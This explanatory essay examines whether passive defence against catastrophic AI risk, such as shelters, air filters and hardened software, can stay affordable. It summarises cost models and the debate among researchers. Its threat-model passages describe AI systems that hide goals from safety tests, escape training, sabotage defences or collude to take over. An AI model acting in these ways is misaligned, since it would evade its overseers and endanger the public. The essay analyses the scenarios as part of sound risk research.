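# Passive defence against catastrophic AI risk: the dispute over whether its cost is unbounded

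## What passive defence is and what "unbounded cost" can mean

Passive defence means protecting potential victims, rather than acting against the attacker, so that an attack does little harm. Examples include shelters, vaccines, filtered air, stockpiles and hardened software.

People who study catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how far such protection can go. Some think the cost of protecting against advanced AI, or against people armed with it, will exceed any budget. They argue that societies must prevent attacks, and must build the rules, bodies and powers to do so before the danger arrives, which is called proactive institution design. Others expect protection to stay affordable, and still others think the question is badly posed because the answer depends on the attack and the target. Much of the disagreement depends on what "unbounded" means, and it can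 mean at least four things.

### Shelters and interceptors

Cold War planners had to decide whether to spend money on protecting people from nuclear weapons or on shooting the weapons down. In *Active and Passive Defense*, a paper for the RAND Corporation, Latter and Martinelli (1965) called blast shelters passive defence and the interception of bombers and missiles active defence. Both are meant to save lives and the means of recovery, and Latter and Martinelli wanted to know which did so more cheaply.

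Latter and Martinelli argue that below some population density, shelters cost less than the missiles needed to defeat them. The cost of sheltering an area rises with the number of people who live there, but the cost of destroying it depends on its size and the strength of the shelters, not on its population. For shelters that could withstand a blast pressure of 100 pounds per square inch, they put the critical density at roughly 10,000 people per square mile, and 150 million Americans lived in places less crowded than that. The other 30 million lived in dense cities, where the attacker could offset either shelters alone or interceptors alone for less than the defence had cost.

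So the same shelter, against the same missile, was worth its cost in a suburb but not in Manhattan. Latter and Martinelli warned readers not to take their numbers literally, since many of the technical inputs were unknown. They still had more confidence in shelters than in interceptors, because building shelters was ordinary engineering, while nobody could test an interceptor under wartime conditions.

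Shelters could not protect houses and factories, or people who got no warning and could not reach them. Interceptors needed shelters as well, because an enemy could explode warheads on the ground beyond the interceptors' reach and let the wind carry radioactive fallout over the city. In dense areas, a mixture of the two could force the enemy to use up to about twice as many missiles per person killed as either could alone. When Latter and Martinelli counted only lives saved in a well-planned attack on cities, and allowed for their doubts about interceptors, they favoured spending everything on shelters. They nevertheless recommended putting most of the money into shelters and some into missile defence, because missile defence could protect property, might stop a small attack completely, and could give people time to reach the shelters when warning was short. Defence against bombers would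 also be exceedingly difficult without it.

### Prevention

Prevention, a third kind of measure, keeps an attack from being launched, which neither a shelter nor an interceptor does. It works by denying the capability, deterring the actor or policing the activity. Military planners already kept it separate. RAND's *Objectives of the United States Military Posture* treats deterring a general war as one objective, and uses active and passive defences to limit the damage if deterrence fails.

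The three kinds carry over to AI without much trouble:

| | Passive defence | Active defence | Prevention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Hardened code behind several barriers | A monitoring system that spots an intruder in a power grid | An AI model's refusal to help with the attack |
| Disease | Filtered air, ventilation and ultraviolet light | Finding an outbreak and isolating the infected | Screening orders for synthetic DNA |
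| Physical attack | Blast shelters | Missile interceptors | Deterrence by threat of retaliation |

The power-grid monitor and the DNA screening come from a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article, *To defend against malicious AI, the United States needs to build a robust digital immune system* (2025). The clean-air measures come from *My response to AI 2027* (2025), in which Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposes defences against engineered pandemics. He also lists "real-time passive testing" for disease, but this belongs with active defence because a test protects nobody until somebody acts on the result.

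In *Six Thoughts on AI Safety*, Boaz Barak (2025), a computer scientist at Harvard, gives refusal as his example of prevention. He thinks detection matters more, because a determined attacker will look for help elsewhere if one model refuses. Much of what he means by detection, such as checking who the customers are and investigating suspicious use, happens before any attack, so it also counts as prevention.

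The same security software can serve passive or active defence. Lohn (2025), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, describes two strategies for layered computer security. A "blockade" relies on having enough barriers that no attacker gets through them all. In a "delay" strategy, defenders expect every barrier to fall eventually and use each one to slow the intruder until they find and remove him. A firewall is passive defence when used in a blockade, while in a delay strategy it gives defenders time for active defence.

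The attacks could come from three sources. People may misuse AI. In *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues (2024) argue that governments should prepare for what the worst people in the world might do with the most advanced models. AI systems may act against the people who operate them, as in the scenario Buterin examines, in which an AI releases a dozen quietly spreading biological weapons in major cities. And states may use AI against one another, either directly or to build better weapons.

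Unlike the alternatives, passive defence mostly works the same way whoever is attacking. An air filter catches a pathogen regardless of who released it. Deterrence needs an opponent with something to lose, and refusals by one company's model don't stop a state that has trained its own.

### The balance between attack and defence

The offence-defence balance compares the cost of an attack with the cost of defeating it, for a stated attacker, defender and objective. *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (Corsi, Kilian and Mallah, 2024) traces the idea to the study of war, where scholars use it to judge how likely conflict is. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera proposed measuring it by either the chance that a determined aggressor could conquer a state with comparable resources or the resource advantage the aggressor would need for a given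 chance of success.

Van Evera also warns that conquering is almost never easier than defending. By "offense dominant" he means only that attack is easier than usual, not that it is easier than defence.

Writers on computer security have broadened the term further. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) stays close to the military meaning, which is how much each side must invest to win compared with the other. Lohn, in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), notes that it can also refer to the extent of the damage, or to difficulty and inconvenience. These measures can diverge, since attacks may come to require less investment while each one does less harm.

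For questions about budgets, the useful measure is the cost ratio, which is the defender's cost divided by the attacker's. If an attacker spends $1 million and the defender must spend $3 million to cancel the effect, the ratio is 3. A ratio above 1 favours the attacker. Latter and Martinelli called this fraction the "exchange ratio", and they report the US defence secretary's estimate that missile defence was at a disadvantage by a factor of about two or more.

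Some sources divide the attacker's cost by the defender's and others do the reverse, which causes confusion. Glaser and Kaufmann (1998), in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, divide the cost of the attacker's forces by the cost of the defender's, so a higher ratio favours the defender. By their measure, the $3 million defence against the $1 million attack would have a ratio of one third.

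*The Adversarial Discount* (2026), a mathematical model of AI in cybersecurity, uses a ratio of effectiveness instead of cost. The ratio is how much one more unit of attack raises insecurity, divided by how much one more unit of defence lowers it. If an extra dollar of attack raises the chance of a breach by two percentage points and an extra dollar of defence lowers it by one, the ratio is 2, and the defender needs two dollars to cancel the attacker's one. For small changes, this ratio therefore equals the cost ratio, and a higher value is worse for the defender in both. The ratio can change as either side spends more, so its value at today's spending may not hold at ten times that amount.

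A high ratio of the defender's spending to the attacker's does not by itself make the defender's cost unbounded. At a ratio of 100, an attacker with $1 million forces the defender to spend $100 million, which is a large but finite sum. The defender's cost can grow without limit only if the ratio or the attacker's resources do.

### Four senses of "unbounded"

Let *C* be the least a defender must spend to keep the chance of a catastrophic breach by an attacker of a given ability below some tolerated level. Someone who calls the cost of defence unbounded may mean any of the following.

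1. *C* rises without limit as attackers improve. A company that has to add another barrier each time the number of attempted break-ins multiplies will never be able to stop adding them.
2. *C* rises without limit as the tolerated chance of failure goes to zero. Commercial aviation took decades to get down to about one fatal accident in 16 million flights, as Barak points out, and no airline could buy its way to none at all.
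3. No defence exists at any price. Aaron Scher, commenting on Barak's essay, suggests vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a lower-energy state, which nobody could stop once it had begun.
4. *C* is finite but more than a society can pay in the time it has. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI-safety organisation Redwood Research, imagines in the same discussion that surviving biological attack might require all humans to live inside a laboratory of the highest containment level.

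The cost is literally infinite only under the third meaning. Under the first two, it has no upper limit but is finite for every actual attacker and every risk tolerance above zero. The second meaning becomes the third if someone insists on zero risk, which is a reason to ask what level of safety a pessimist is demanding.

"No ceiling" can also be much less frightening than it sounds. Lohn models a blockade in which each of *n* barriers fails with probability *p*, and *N* independent attacks each have to get through all of them. The chance *L* that at least one attack succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*ⁿ)ᴺ. When *L* and *p*ⁿ are small, rearranging gives the number of barriers needed:

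*n* ≈ ln(*N*/*L*) ÷ ln(1/*p*)

If each barrier fails 43 per cent of the time, a figure from Lohn's example, and the tolerated breach risk is one in a thousand, a million attacks require about 25 barriers and a trillion require about 41. Cutting the tolerated risk to one in a million raises the requirement for a million attacks to about 33. The number of barriers has no upper limit as attacks increase or the tolerated risk falls, but it grows so slowly that the lack of a limit hardly matters.

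The result is very different if attackers get better at beating each barrier. With a million attacks and the original tolerance, the defender needs about 197 barriers if each fails 90 per cent of the time, and about 2,060 if each fails 99 per cent of the time. If each fails 100 per cent of the time, no number is enough, and the defender is in the third situation on the list. So it matters a great deal whether "attackers improve" means that they try more often or more skilfully.

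The formula gives the number of barriers needed, though, not how much money they would cost. Lohn points out that many defences may be hard to run together, because each can slow work down, annoy users or add expense. The formula also assumes that barriers fail independently, so it would not hold if they all shared a flaw. It also leaves out time, and an organisation that needs 197 barriers by next month but can install only ten is in the fourth situation, even if the total cost is modest.

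Hardly anyone claims in print that the cost is literally infinite, and an exchange under Barak's essay shows that someone who seems to claim it may mean something weaker. Barak had argued that intelligence multiplies what attackers can do with their resources, but by a factor that "is not infinite", and that it also helps defenders. Scher objected that advanced AI would bring a century of technological progress in five years, including many very lethal technologies, and that defenders would fail against at least one. Barak took this to mean that the ratio of defence to offence was infinite. Scher replied that he had not meant that, and that he expected the ratio to be finite for the vast majority of dangerous technologies. He compared the problem to an asteroid heading for Earth 200 years ago. Deflecting it would have been possible in principle, but far beyond what people in 1825 could have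 done in a few years.

That is the fourth sense, and it is a serious claim even if the cost is finite. A society that cannot pay for a defence in time is as exposed as one for which no defence exists, but the remedies differ. An earlier start, more wealth or a delay in the attacker's progress can each fix a shortage of time, but none of them helps where no defence exists. In that case, as Scher says of vacuum decay, the only remedy is to stop anyone from triggering the catastrophe.

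An infinite loss is different from all four. It describes how bad a failure of defence would be, and therefore what defence is worth, which is what spending rules for very large losses are meant to determine. Someone may regard human extinction as an infinite loss and also believe that $20 billion of air filters would avert it. Conversely, there may be no sum a shopkeeper could raise that would keep a determined intelligence agency out of his website, even though he would lose only a week's orders if it got in.

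## The case that defence costs outrun any budget

Writers who doubt that passive defence can keep up with advanced AI give several separate reasons, which support different senses of "unbounded". None claims that protection would cost an infinite amount. *AI Safety Paradox* does discuss the idea of infinitely many ways to attack, but it sides with the defenders and raises the idea as a possible limit on its own optimism. It also accepts that its argument would fail if attackers could cut their costs massively and defenders could not.

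### One open route is enough

A defender has to guard every weak point because an attacker needs only one. Barten and Martin (2025), in *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, call this the "many-to-one" problem and think it explains why attackers have often won in the past. They ask whether, in a world with several "takeover-level" AI systems (ones able to seize control from humanity), the systems that obey their operators could protect everyone from those that don't.

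The many-to-one problem supports the claim that the cost of defence rises without limit as attackers improve, but only if the attack surface keeps growing too. Protecting a fixed number of points can be expensive, but the cost has a limit. A town with 10,000 doors needs 10,000 locks, and can stop buying once it has them. Pessimists expect the attack surface to keep growing because an AI that can do original science would keep finding new kinds of vulnerability.

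Thiessen, in *Michael Thiessen's Shortform*, illustrates how much a defender might have to protect. Suppose an AI is guarding a house. Another AI could cut off the electricity or fry the guard's processor with a laser. Thiessen concludes that the guard cannot just wait for attacks, and would have to monitor and control far more of the world than the house. That would be prevention rather than passive defence. But Thiessen doesn't estimate what any of this would cost, and some of the threats have ordinary solutions, such as the generators hospitals already keep for power cuts.

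Defenders usually respond to imperfect protection by adding layers. Barten and Martin compare these layers to stacked slices of Swiss cheese, each covering holes in the others. Under what they call the single domain theorem, the whole defence fails if attackers can win in one domain and winning there is enough for a takeover. Layers help only when the attacker has to pass through them, so excellent computer security, for example, does not stop an airborne virus.

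This claim is conditional, and Barten and Martin don't prove that its condition holds. The conclusion follows almost by definition once they assume that attackers can win in some domain and that winning there is enough, but it is harder to show that such a domain exists. Their candidates include long-term planning, manipulating people, hacking and inventing new technology, though they say it is unclear how strong an AI would have to be in any of these. They think the ability to make an incredibly deadly biological weapon might plausibly be enough. They also rate the current balance between attackers and defenders in several areas, and judge that biology strongly favours attackers and computer security moderately favours them. They call these ratings speculative.

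What the theorem shows about cost depends on what "win" means. If attackers would succeed however much defenders spent, the theorem supports the claim that no defence exists at any price. If they would succeed only against the defences likely to be in place, it supports the weaker claim that a society could not pay in time. A pathogen that no filter could catch would meet the stronger condition, while one that killed people because nobody had bought filters would meet only the weaker one. If every domain has an affordable defence, the total cost is the sum of the separate costs, and the theorem does not increase it.

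Barten and Martin's own examples suggest that the number of steps in an attack matters. In one, an AI escapes from training, persuades somebody to copy it onto a computer connected to a weapon of mass destruction, fires the weapon, and threatens to fire again. Defenders have very few chances to interrupt this attack. In a longer example, a fictional logistics system called LogiCore-7 passes its safety tests while hiding a goal of increasing its control. It plants copies of itself and breaks into warehouse machinery, but security monitors detect the odd traffic, other monitors detect its unusual use of computing power, and people isolate it in time. Most of these defences are active. Barten and Martin conclude that the overall balance is uncertain.

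Even a defence that works has to reach everyone who needs it. *The Dual Use Gap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, welcomes OpenAI's Daybreak proposal to use AI for defensive tasks such as reviewing code and detecting attacks, but raises the concern that the gap between harmful and protective uses will widen faster than anyone can distribute the protection. A leading AI company can hire incident responders and use its own most advanced models, while a three-person start-up can do neither. If attackers can reach larger targets through small firms, this is a weakest-link problem. It supports the claim that a society would run out of time rather than money, since the cost of protecting the small firms is finite.

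### Too many threats at once

Aaron Scher's objection to Barak's essay, which envisions a century of technological progress in five years, rests on the number of threats and would hold even if no single one were unstoppable. He mentions nuclear and biological weapons, tiny self-directed robots, vacuum decay and mirror bacteria, which are hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in ordinary life. Each dangerous technology gives defenders another chance to fail. Scher argues that an optimist would have to believe that defence is technically possible and that defenders will have enough warning in every case. Humanity has survived nuclear weapons so far, but with a few very close calls, and he doubts that it would survive several more such dangers in a few years.

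Scher gives no figures. As an illustration, if defenders have a 90 per cent chance of coping with each of ten such technologies, and the outcomes are independent, they have only about a 35 per cent chance of coping with all ten. If their chance is 99 per cent each time, the overall chance rises to about 90 per cent.

Except in the case of vacuum decay, the argument supports the same claim as Scher's asteroid comparison, that the cost of defence is finite but more than a society can pay in the time it has.

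However, the outcomes are probably not independent. The same air filters work against many pathogens, so defending against a tenth engineered virus may require little beyond the defences built for the ninth. A government that prepares well for one danger is also likely to prepare well for others. Defenders are therefore more likely to cope with every threat than multiplying the probabilities suggests. Scher's list also mixes existing weapons with physics that may never be usable.

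Scher's argument also depends on who makes the discoveries first. Barak expects well-behaved AI systems, as long as they dominate the others, to find each dangerous technology first and leave time to prepare. Scher thinks optimists should have to justify that expectation, although he allows that he may be placing too much of the burden of proof on them. Deciding who bears that burden doesn't establish how likely survival is, and neither of them has evidence about how much warning defenders would get.

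In a separate comment on whether the world would be safer with fewer projects building advanced AI, Scher thinks more broadly that if one group tried to destroy humanity and another with similar resources tried to protect it, humanity would be destroyed. His reasons are that people die easily and stay dead, and that they care so much about their families that extorting a few people might be enough to gain control. It also seems to him that engineered pandemics and autonomous weapons favour attackers, "Maybe not 1000:1, but definitely not 1:1".

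Scher describes these claims as intuitions, and he grants that killing everyone with current technology would be pretty hard. Even if defence costs 1000 times as much as attack, defenders with more than a thousand times the attackers' resources could still prevail, so the claim is worrying mainly if the two sides have anywhere near equal resources. His point about extortion is harder to answer with passive defence, because a shelter defeats a threat only if its owners trust it enough to refuse the demand.

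In the discussion of *Six Thoughts on AI Safety*, Ryan Greenblatt describes one threat that a defence budget might have to cover. He thinks about 50 specialists trying to do as much damage as possible could in principle build mirror bacteria, which would most likely kill the majority of humans and might well kill more than 95 per cent. Another participant thought the project too difficult and expected countermeasures to work.

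Greenblatt guesses that defence would not be at much of a disadvantage once technology had reached its limits. But getting there might require people to become emulated minds, running as software, unless they all moved into sealed laboratories. If attackers could easily destroy any fixed location, people might have to give up living on Earth and keep moving unpredictably. The cost is finite in principle, but most people would think they had lost what they were trying to protect. Greenblatt adds that preventing a rogue superintelligence from existing for long could avoid the need for any of this.

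### Defenders who need permission

Byrnes (2022) argues in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* that well-behaved AI systems would fail to provide this defence in many scenarios, according to an AI-generated abstract of the post. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work.) The reasons given in the abstract include an imbalance between attack and defence, a shortage of resources, and people's lack of trust in the good systems. Responsible owners would hesitate to let an AI act aggressively across the world if they were not sure they could control it.

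In his abstract, Byrnes is pessimistic about better computer security, global coordination and more resilient societies as solutions. The measures that might work are extreme: forcibly stopping everyone from building AGI, relying on a friendly AGI that people would be unable to correct, or building a massive defence system after an AI catastrophe has already happened. Byrnes thinks it unlikely that anyone would implement them.

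Barten and Martin add a legal difficulty. An AI that obeys its operators has to follow the law, because the operators are liable for what it does. An AI run by a private security company could protect clients' own systems but might have few legal options outside them. A police AI would have to wait until somebody broke the law in its jurisdiction, and an army's AI would risk starting a war if it acted abroad. Meanwhile, the hostile AI could copy itself onto hacked servers and hire people with stolen money. If it found a way to take power without breaking any law, the police could not act against it.

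Defenders would have some advantages too, such as public credibility and the cooperation of the authorities. Governments could also loosen the rules for defensive AI, although Barten and Martin warn that this could itself be dangerous.

Legal limits and mistrust mostly hinder active defence, since nobody needs a warrant to filter the air in an office or repair their own software. These obstacles make passive defence more expensive only indirectly, because the filters and software also have to withstand the attackers that nobody is allowed to pursue. If attacks are also cheap compared with protection, that added cost could become very large. Trust and legal authority take years to build, and money does little to speed this up. This supports the claim that a society could not pay in time, but it doesn't show that the cost has no upper limit.

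Seth Herd, commenting on Barten and Martin's post, expects defences to fail as attackers improve. He thinks measures like theirs could work against AGI but not really against a superintelligence that invents and plans at a truly superhuman level. He therefore calls them a stopgap that would improve safety for months to years. He concludes that the only long-term answer is probably either stopping the spread of such AI or a benevolent takeover.

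### Damage is easy and repair is hard

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, start with a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk, which would help her climb higher but not prevent the fall. Giving it to her would be a mistake, because she would fall from a greater height. They argue that AI safety measures may likewise postpone the first serious failure until AI is more powerful and the failure is worse. They define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths. They admit that the conclusion is highly implausible, and want readers to work out which premise to reject.

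One reply is to limit the harm when something goes wrong, as a net does for a falling climber. Cappelen and colleagues call this mitigation, and it covers much of what passive defence does. They accept ordinary examples, such as developing an antiviral drug against a virus that an AI is about to release. But they think mitigation would do little to prevent a final catastrophe, for several reasons.

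Protection depends on fallible people, rules and devices, and proponents of this argument think there is a realistic limit to how reliable these can become. Protection also needs a precision that damage does not. They compare safety to darts. Hitting a bullseye that fills a tenth of the board can be more than ten times as hard as hitting the board, and hitting the inner tenth of the bullseye can be more than ten times as hard again. Similarly, anyone can make a ripple in a pond by throwing a rock, but cancelling the ripple would take very fine control. Even if protection kept pace with danger on average, it would sometimes fall behind by chance, and each lapse would matter more as AI became more powerful.

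The dartboard supports the claim that the cost rises without limit as the tolerated chance of failure approaches zero. It also implies a steep rise, with each tenfold cut in risk costing more than ten times as much. In Lohn's model of independent barriers, by contrast, a thousandfold cut in risk took only about a third more barriers. The limit on human reliability, if it exists, supports a stronger claim, that no amount of spending can reduce the risk below a certain level.

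Cappelen and colleagues think such extreme reliability may be necessary because the harm AI could do may have no upper limit. Suppose a society will accept an expected loss of 1,000 lives. It can then tolerate a one-in-a-thousand chance of a million deaths, but only a one-in-eight-million chance of losing all eight billion people. The tolerable chance of failure keeps shrinking towards zero as the possible harm grows, unless extinction is the worst that can happen, in which case it stops at one in eight million. Cappelen and colleagues concede that if damage has a maximum, their argument applies only up to the point at which a failure might be fatal. They doubt that damage has a maximum, because an AI could also enslave and torture people for eternity.

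For passive defence, the weakest premise is that protection has to be as precise as repair. Cappelen and colleagues introduce mitigation with the examples of a net and some padding at the foot of the cliff, which can be put in place without knowing exactly how the climber will fall. But when they argue that mitigation is harder than prevention, they discuss undoing harm that has already begun, as in the ripple example. A harbour wall can protect against waves without matching the shape of each one. Precision would matter more against an intelligent attacker who looked for gaps in the wall, but the attacker would then need precision too, and causing damage would no longer be the easier task.

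The argument about chance lapses also works only if lapses don't become rare too quickly. If the chance of a disastrous lapse were 1 per cent in the first decade and halved every decade after that, the total chance would never exceed 2 per cent.

Cappelen and colleagues also worry that mitigation could do harm by changing when failures happen. Suppose the damage equals the square of the number of years before AI fails. A failure after exactly ten years does 100 units of damage. An even chance of failure after five or fifteen years has the same average delay but does 125 units on average, because the later failure does 225. This would matter if protection encouraged companies to build more powerful AI or made the timing of failures less predictable. Stockpiling masks would have little influence on either, so the worry is a weaker reason to avoid it. Cappelen and colleagues also allow that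 handles fixed to the rock could be a great idea even if they helped the climber get higher, because she could grab them to slow her fall.

### What the arguments have in common

All of these arguments assume that a single failure could be beyond recovery. For Barten and Martin that failure is a takeover, for Scher it is one technology that defenders cannot handle, and for Cappelen and colleagues it is a final catastrophe after a series of smaller ones. A society that could rebuild after heavy losses would not need to succeed every time. It could learn from each attack and spend more where its defences had failed.

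They also assume that the attack takes place, because prevention has failed or nobody has tried it. But prevention has a many-to-one problem too. Scher compares each independent project to build AGI to a draw from an urn that contains some dangerous systems. If each draw had a 5 per cent chance of producing one, ten independent draws would have about a 40 per cent chance of producing at least one. He therefore wants fewer and more controlled projects. An inspector also has to find every secret laboratory, much as the householder has to check every window.

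The remaining shared premise is that AI helps attackers more, or sooner, than it helps defenders. Without it, defenders would improve along with attackers, and there would be no particular reason to expect the cost of protection to outgrow the budget. The premise is most doubtful where both sides need the same discovery. An AI that can find a software flaw for an intruder can also find it for the programmer who will fix it, so the outcome depends heavily on who looks first and how long the fix takes to reach everyone.

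## The case that defence stays affordable

People who expect protection to stay affordable point out that defenders will have AI too. Richard Socher, founder of the AI search company You.com, makes the simplest version of this case in *AI Safety Paradox*, using one line of arithmetic.

### Covering every weak point

Suppose a defender has a budget *B*, and dealing with one weak point costs *c*. The defender can then deal with *B*/*c* of them. Socher assumes that the number of weak points, *N*, is large but finite, and that *c* is mostly the cost of intelligence. As AI makes intelligence cheaper, *c* falls, and once *B*/*c* reaches *N* the defender can deal with every weak point, leaving no opening for an attacker who needs only one.

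For example, a company with $10 million and 100,000 weak points can fix a tenth of them at $1,000 each. At $100 each it can fix them all, and at $10 each it can do so with $9 million left over.

Socher calls this a paradox because many people expect cheap intelligence to increase the attacker's advantage. He grants that an attack probably costs less than the defence against it, but thinks the difference stops mattering as both costs approach zero. He also expects defenders to have more money in most cases, since the world has more to spend on stopping deadly viruses than anyone spends on making them. And if both sides use the same open-source models, defenders can predict what attackers will try.

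If he is right, the cost of defence stays bounded as attackers improve. The total cost is *c* × *N*, which shrinks as *c* falls.

Socher accepts that his argument would fail if costs fell only for attackers. This could happen even if both sides had the same AI, because a hospital has to test a software fix before installing it on equipment that keeps patients alive, while an intruder doesn't have to take that precaution. His argument would also fail if the number of weak points were infinite. Socher doubts this, saying that only about 40,000 kinds of virus could viably attack the human body. But that figure came from an AI agent on his own company's website, and it partly reflects which viruses would be stable as they evolved. A weapon might not need that stability if it had to work for only a few months.

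The argument can also fail with a finite number of weak points, if *N* grows as fast as *c* falls. Suppose AI makes each flaw ten times cheaper to fix, but people respond by running ten times as much software, with ten times as many flaws, so the total cost stays the same. Socher connects his argument to the Jevons paradox, the observation that people may use more of a resource in total when they use it more efficiently, and code could easily be such a resource.

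Partial coverage is also a problem. When the company in the example has fixed 99 per cent of its weak points, 1,000 remain. An attacker who tries points at random needs about 100 attempts to find one of them. AI makes those attempts cheaper, so faster search may help attackers before it helps defenders.

The biggest gap in the argument is that protecting everyone from a flaw is a separate cost from finding it. Socher imagines a superintelligent AI that models every possible mutation of every pathogen and prepares vaccines before any outbreak. Cheap intelligence might make the vaccine designs almost free. But if there were 40,000 viruses, vaccinating eight billion people against each would take 320 trillion doses. Even at a dollar a dose, this would cost more than the world economy produces in a year.

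A sensible government would keep vaccine designs on file and manufacture a vaccine only when the virus appeared. This would cost far less than manufacturing vaccines in advance, but it would work only if factories and clinics could produce and deliver the vaccine faster than the virus spread. Alternatively, the government could invest in protection that works against many pathogens at once, such as air filters.

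### Protection that spreads as fast as the attack

Vitalik Buterin prefers this kind of broad protection. In 2023 he proposed a programme called d/acc, in which "acc" stands for acceleration and "d" for several words, including defensive, decentralised, democratic and differential. Buterin (2025) explains in *d/acc: one year later* that it aims to speed up technologies that help people protect themselves more than they help anyone do harm, without giving central authorities more power. He wants protection that works whether or not "the good guys (or good AIs)" are in charge. He argues that a central authority can itself be the source of the danger, and he thinks government-funded virus research may have caused the Covid-19 pandemic.

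Buterin imagines a pandemic in 2042 to show how the programme might work. Scientists have sequenced the virus, and people have updated their pocket air testers to detect it. Instructions for making a vaccine in any modern medical facility follow within weeks. Most people do nothing and rely on the filters already in their buildings. About 60 per cent wear a mask when their tester beeps and stay at home if they are infected. The disease is gone within two months, although simulations suggest it might have been five times worse than Covid-19 twenty years earlier.

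The 60 per cent figure matters because an epidemic dies out once each infected person infects fewer than one other on average, so the defence can work even if many people ignore it. One careless user may be enough to let an intruder into a computer network, but against a contagious disease, the average level of protection matters more than the least protected person, at least if the attacker releases the disease in only a few places.

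Buterin gives rough estimates of this in his response to *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. He guesses that better air could cut transmission fourfold, immediate testing and quarantine threefold, and boosting the immune system in the airways by a factor of 1.5. Together, these would cut transmission 18-fold. A person with measles typically infects 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity, so the combined measures would reduce even measles to about one new infection per case or fewer.

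These figures are guesses, and multiplying them assumes that everyone has all the protections. If only half of transmission takes place in buildings with clean air, the fourfold reduction becomes 1.6-fold, and the total reduction falls from 18-fold to about sevenfold. That would still stop a virus whose carriers each infect three or four people, but not measles. So protection can work despite some gaps, but how many depends on how contagious the attacker can make the disease.

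### The second-strongest AI

In the worse of the two endings of *AI 2027*, the AI's biological weapons kill nearly everyone in 2030. Buterin objects that the scenario gives the leading AI almost godlike powers while everyone else's ability to defend themselves stays about the same. *AI 2027* also predicts cures for cancer and even ageing by 2029, and Buterin finds it implausible that people with such medicine would lack a wearable device that could print and inject a treatment for a new infection.

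He uses the same reasoning to answer the problem of reaching everyone. If the strongest AI can cover the world's forests and fields with factories and solar farms by 2030, he argues, the second-strongest can install sensors, lamps and filters in buildings by then. Robots that make it cheap to build weapons can also fit air filters cheaply. Installation would then get cheaper along with design, as Socher's argument requires.

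Buterin thinks software will eventually favour defenders even more strongly. An attacker with the only superintelligent bug finder will find plenty of bugs in the short term. But if everyone has one, developers can find the bugs before releasing the code, when there is only one copy to fix. He expects flaws to remain where people struggle to specify what they want a program to do, and in unimportant software, where companies will prefer to add features. But he doesn't think either exception covers the systems that keep people alive. He acknowledges that he is more optimistic than most security experts.

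He thinks a full biological war with an AI would still be extremely dangerous, and his arguments about disease don't cover mirror organisms or mosquito-sized killer drones, though he thinks neither would give an AI a sudden, clean victory. But he thinks defence can be useful well below the level needed for complete safety. An AI that is already powerful has a lot to lose, so a high chance that its attack would partly fail might deter it. Passive defence would then help prevent attacks as well as limit their harm, and it wouldn't have to meet as high a standard. The risk of partial failure wouldn't deter a small group that wanted to kill as many people as possible and didn't expect to survive.

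Buterin sets three conditions for this. Local authorities that the hostile AI doesn't control must run physical security. The AI must be unable to hack everyone's defences at once, and it must not control information so completely that people no longer want to defend themselves. To meet the last condition, he proposes that people have their own AI systems, run locally and loyal to them, to help them resist manipulation. Getting everyone to use one within a few years would be very difficult, so he would settle for protecting politicians, civil servants and other key decision makers first.

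He argues that defence is unrealistic if one actor gets very far ahead and nobody else at least partly keeps up. He therefore thinks it is risky to oppose open-source AI on principle, or to help one well-meaning company win the race. If a single dominant AI turned out to have bad goals, nobody would have the means to resist it.

### Would the second-strongest AI help?

Kokotajlo (2025), replying in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, concedes that careful preparation and a rival AI on humanity's side could foil any particular plan of attack, including one using biological weapons. He also shares the worry about opposing open-source AI. But he doesn't expect such a rival to exist. He thinks the leading companies will merge with, buy up or squash their competitors, and that a friendly AI six months behind a hostile one would probably lose. He would be more hopeful if several US companies stayed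 within three months of the leader. Even then, at least one would need an AI it could trust, and he expects that making an AI trustworthy would delay a company by more than three months.

In the same discussion, Abram Demski points out that the defences would come from AI. If the best systems all belonged to a hostile coalition, they could fail to produce a crucial defence, or produce a poor one. This would leave defenders with no defence at any price, because the attacker would be their only supplier.

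Tom Davidson is more optimistic. He thinks a six-month delay might not matter, because building physical infrastructure takes years and so would an AI takeover. He also doubts that an AI could hold back useful defences without being caught. A company could ask it for the 50 most promising projects, ask human experts for 50 of their own, and be suspicious if the AI missed an obviously good one. Kokotajlo replies that an AI could conspicuously fund all sorts of defensive projects except the ones that would stop it. Some people would notice the omission, but he doesn't think they could persuade enough of their colleagues that it was sinister.

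Having several competing AI systems might not help if all of them had bad goals. Lukas Finnveden thinks they would probably cooperate to overthrow humanity and share what they gained. Davidson asks why one of them wouldn't instead make a deal with humans and inform on the others. Finnveden doubts humans would credibly offer enough, and thinks that once the systems were far more intelligent than people, nobody could tell which of them was honest.

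They disagree about whether anyone trustworthy will have an AI near the frontier, not about the price of air filters, and that depends on how companies and governments behave long before an attack. The objection is also weaker against protection that exists before the hostile AI does. Filters and masks already work, and an AI in 2030 cannot sabotage the design of a filter that a school installed in 2027.

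People may still fail to buy protection they could afford. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known pessimists about AI, asks why nobody had built an AI to talk people out of AI-induced psychosis before the problem appeared. He adds that even the Covid-19 pandemic did not lead to massive investment in defences against the next pandemic. These examples are a reason to doubt Buterin's forecast, but not his estimate of what is possible.

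Kokotajlo also defends prevention. Buterin would rather "armor the sheep" than hunt down attackers, because he thinks hunting them everywhere requires a dominant power with universal surveillance. Kokotajlo would prefer armour too, where it is feasible, but he points out that societies deal with murder by catching murderers because they couldn't keep everyone in body armour all the time. He also argues that a country with good defences could still lose a war. France could make its power grid impossible to hack and still be defeated by an army of robots from the combined factories of the United States and China.

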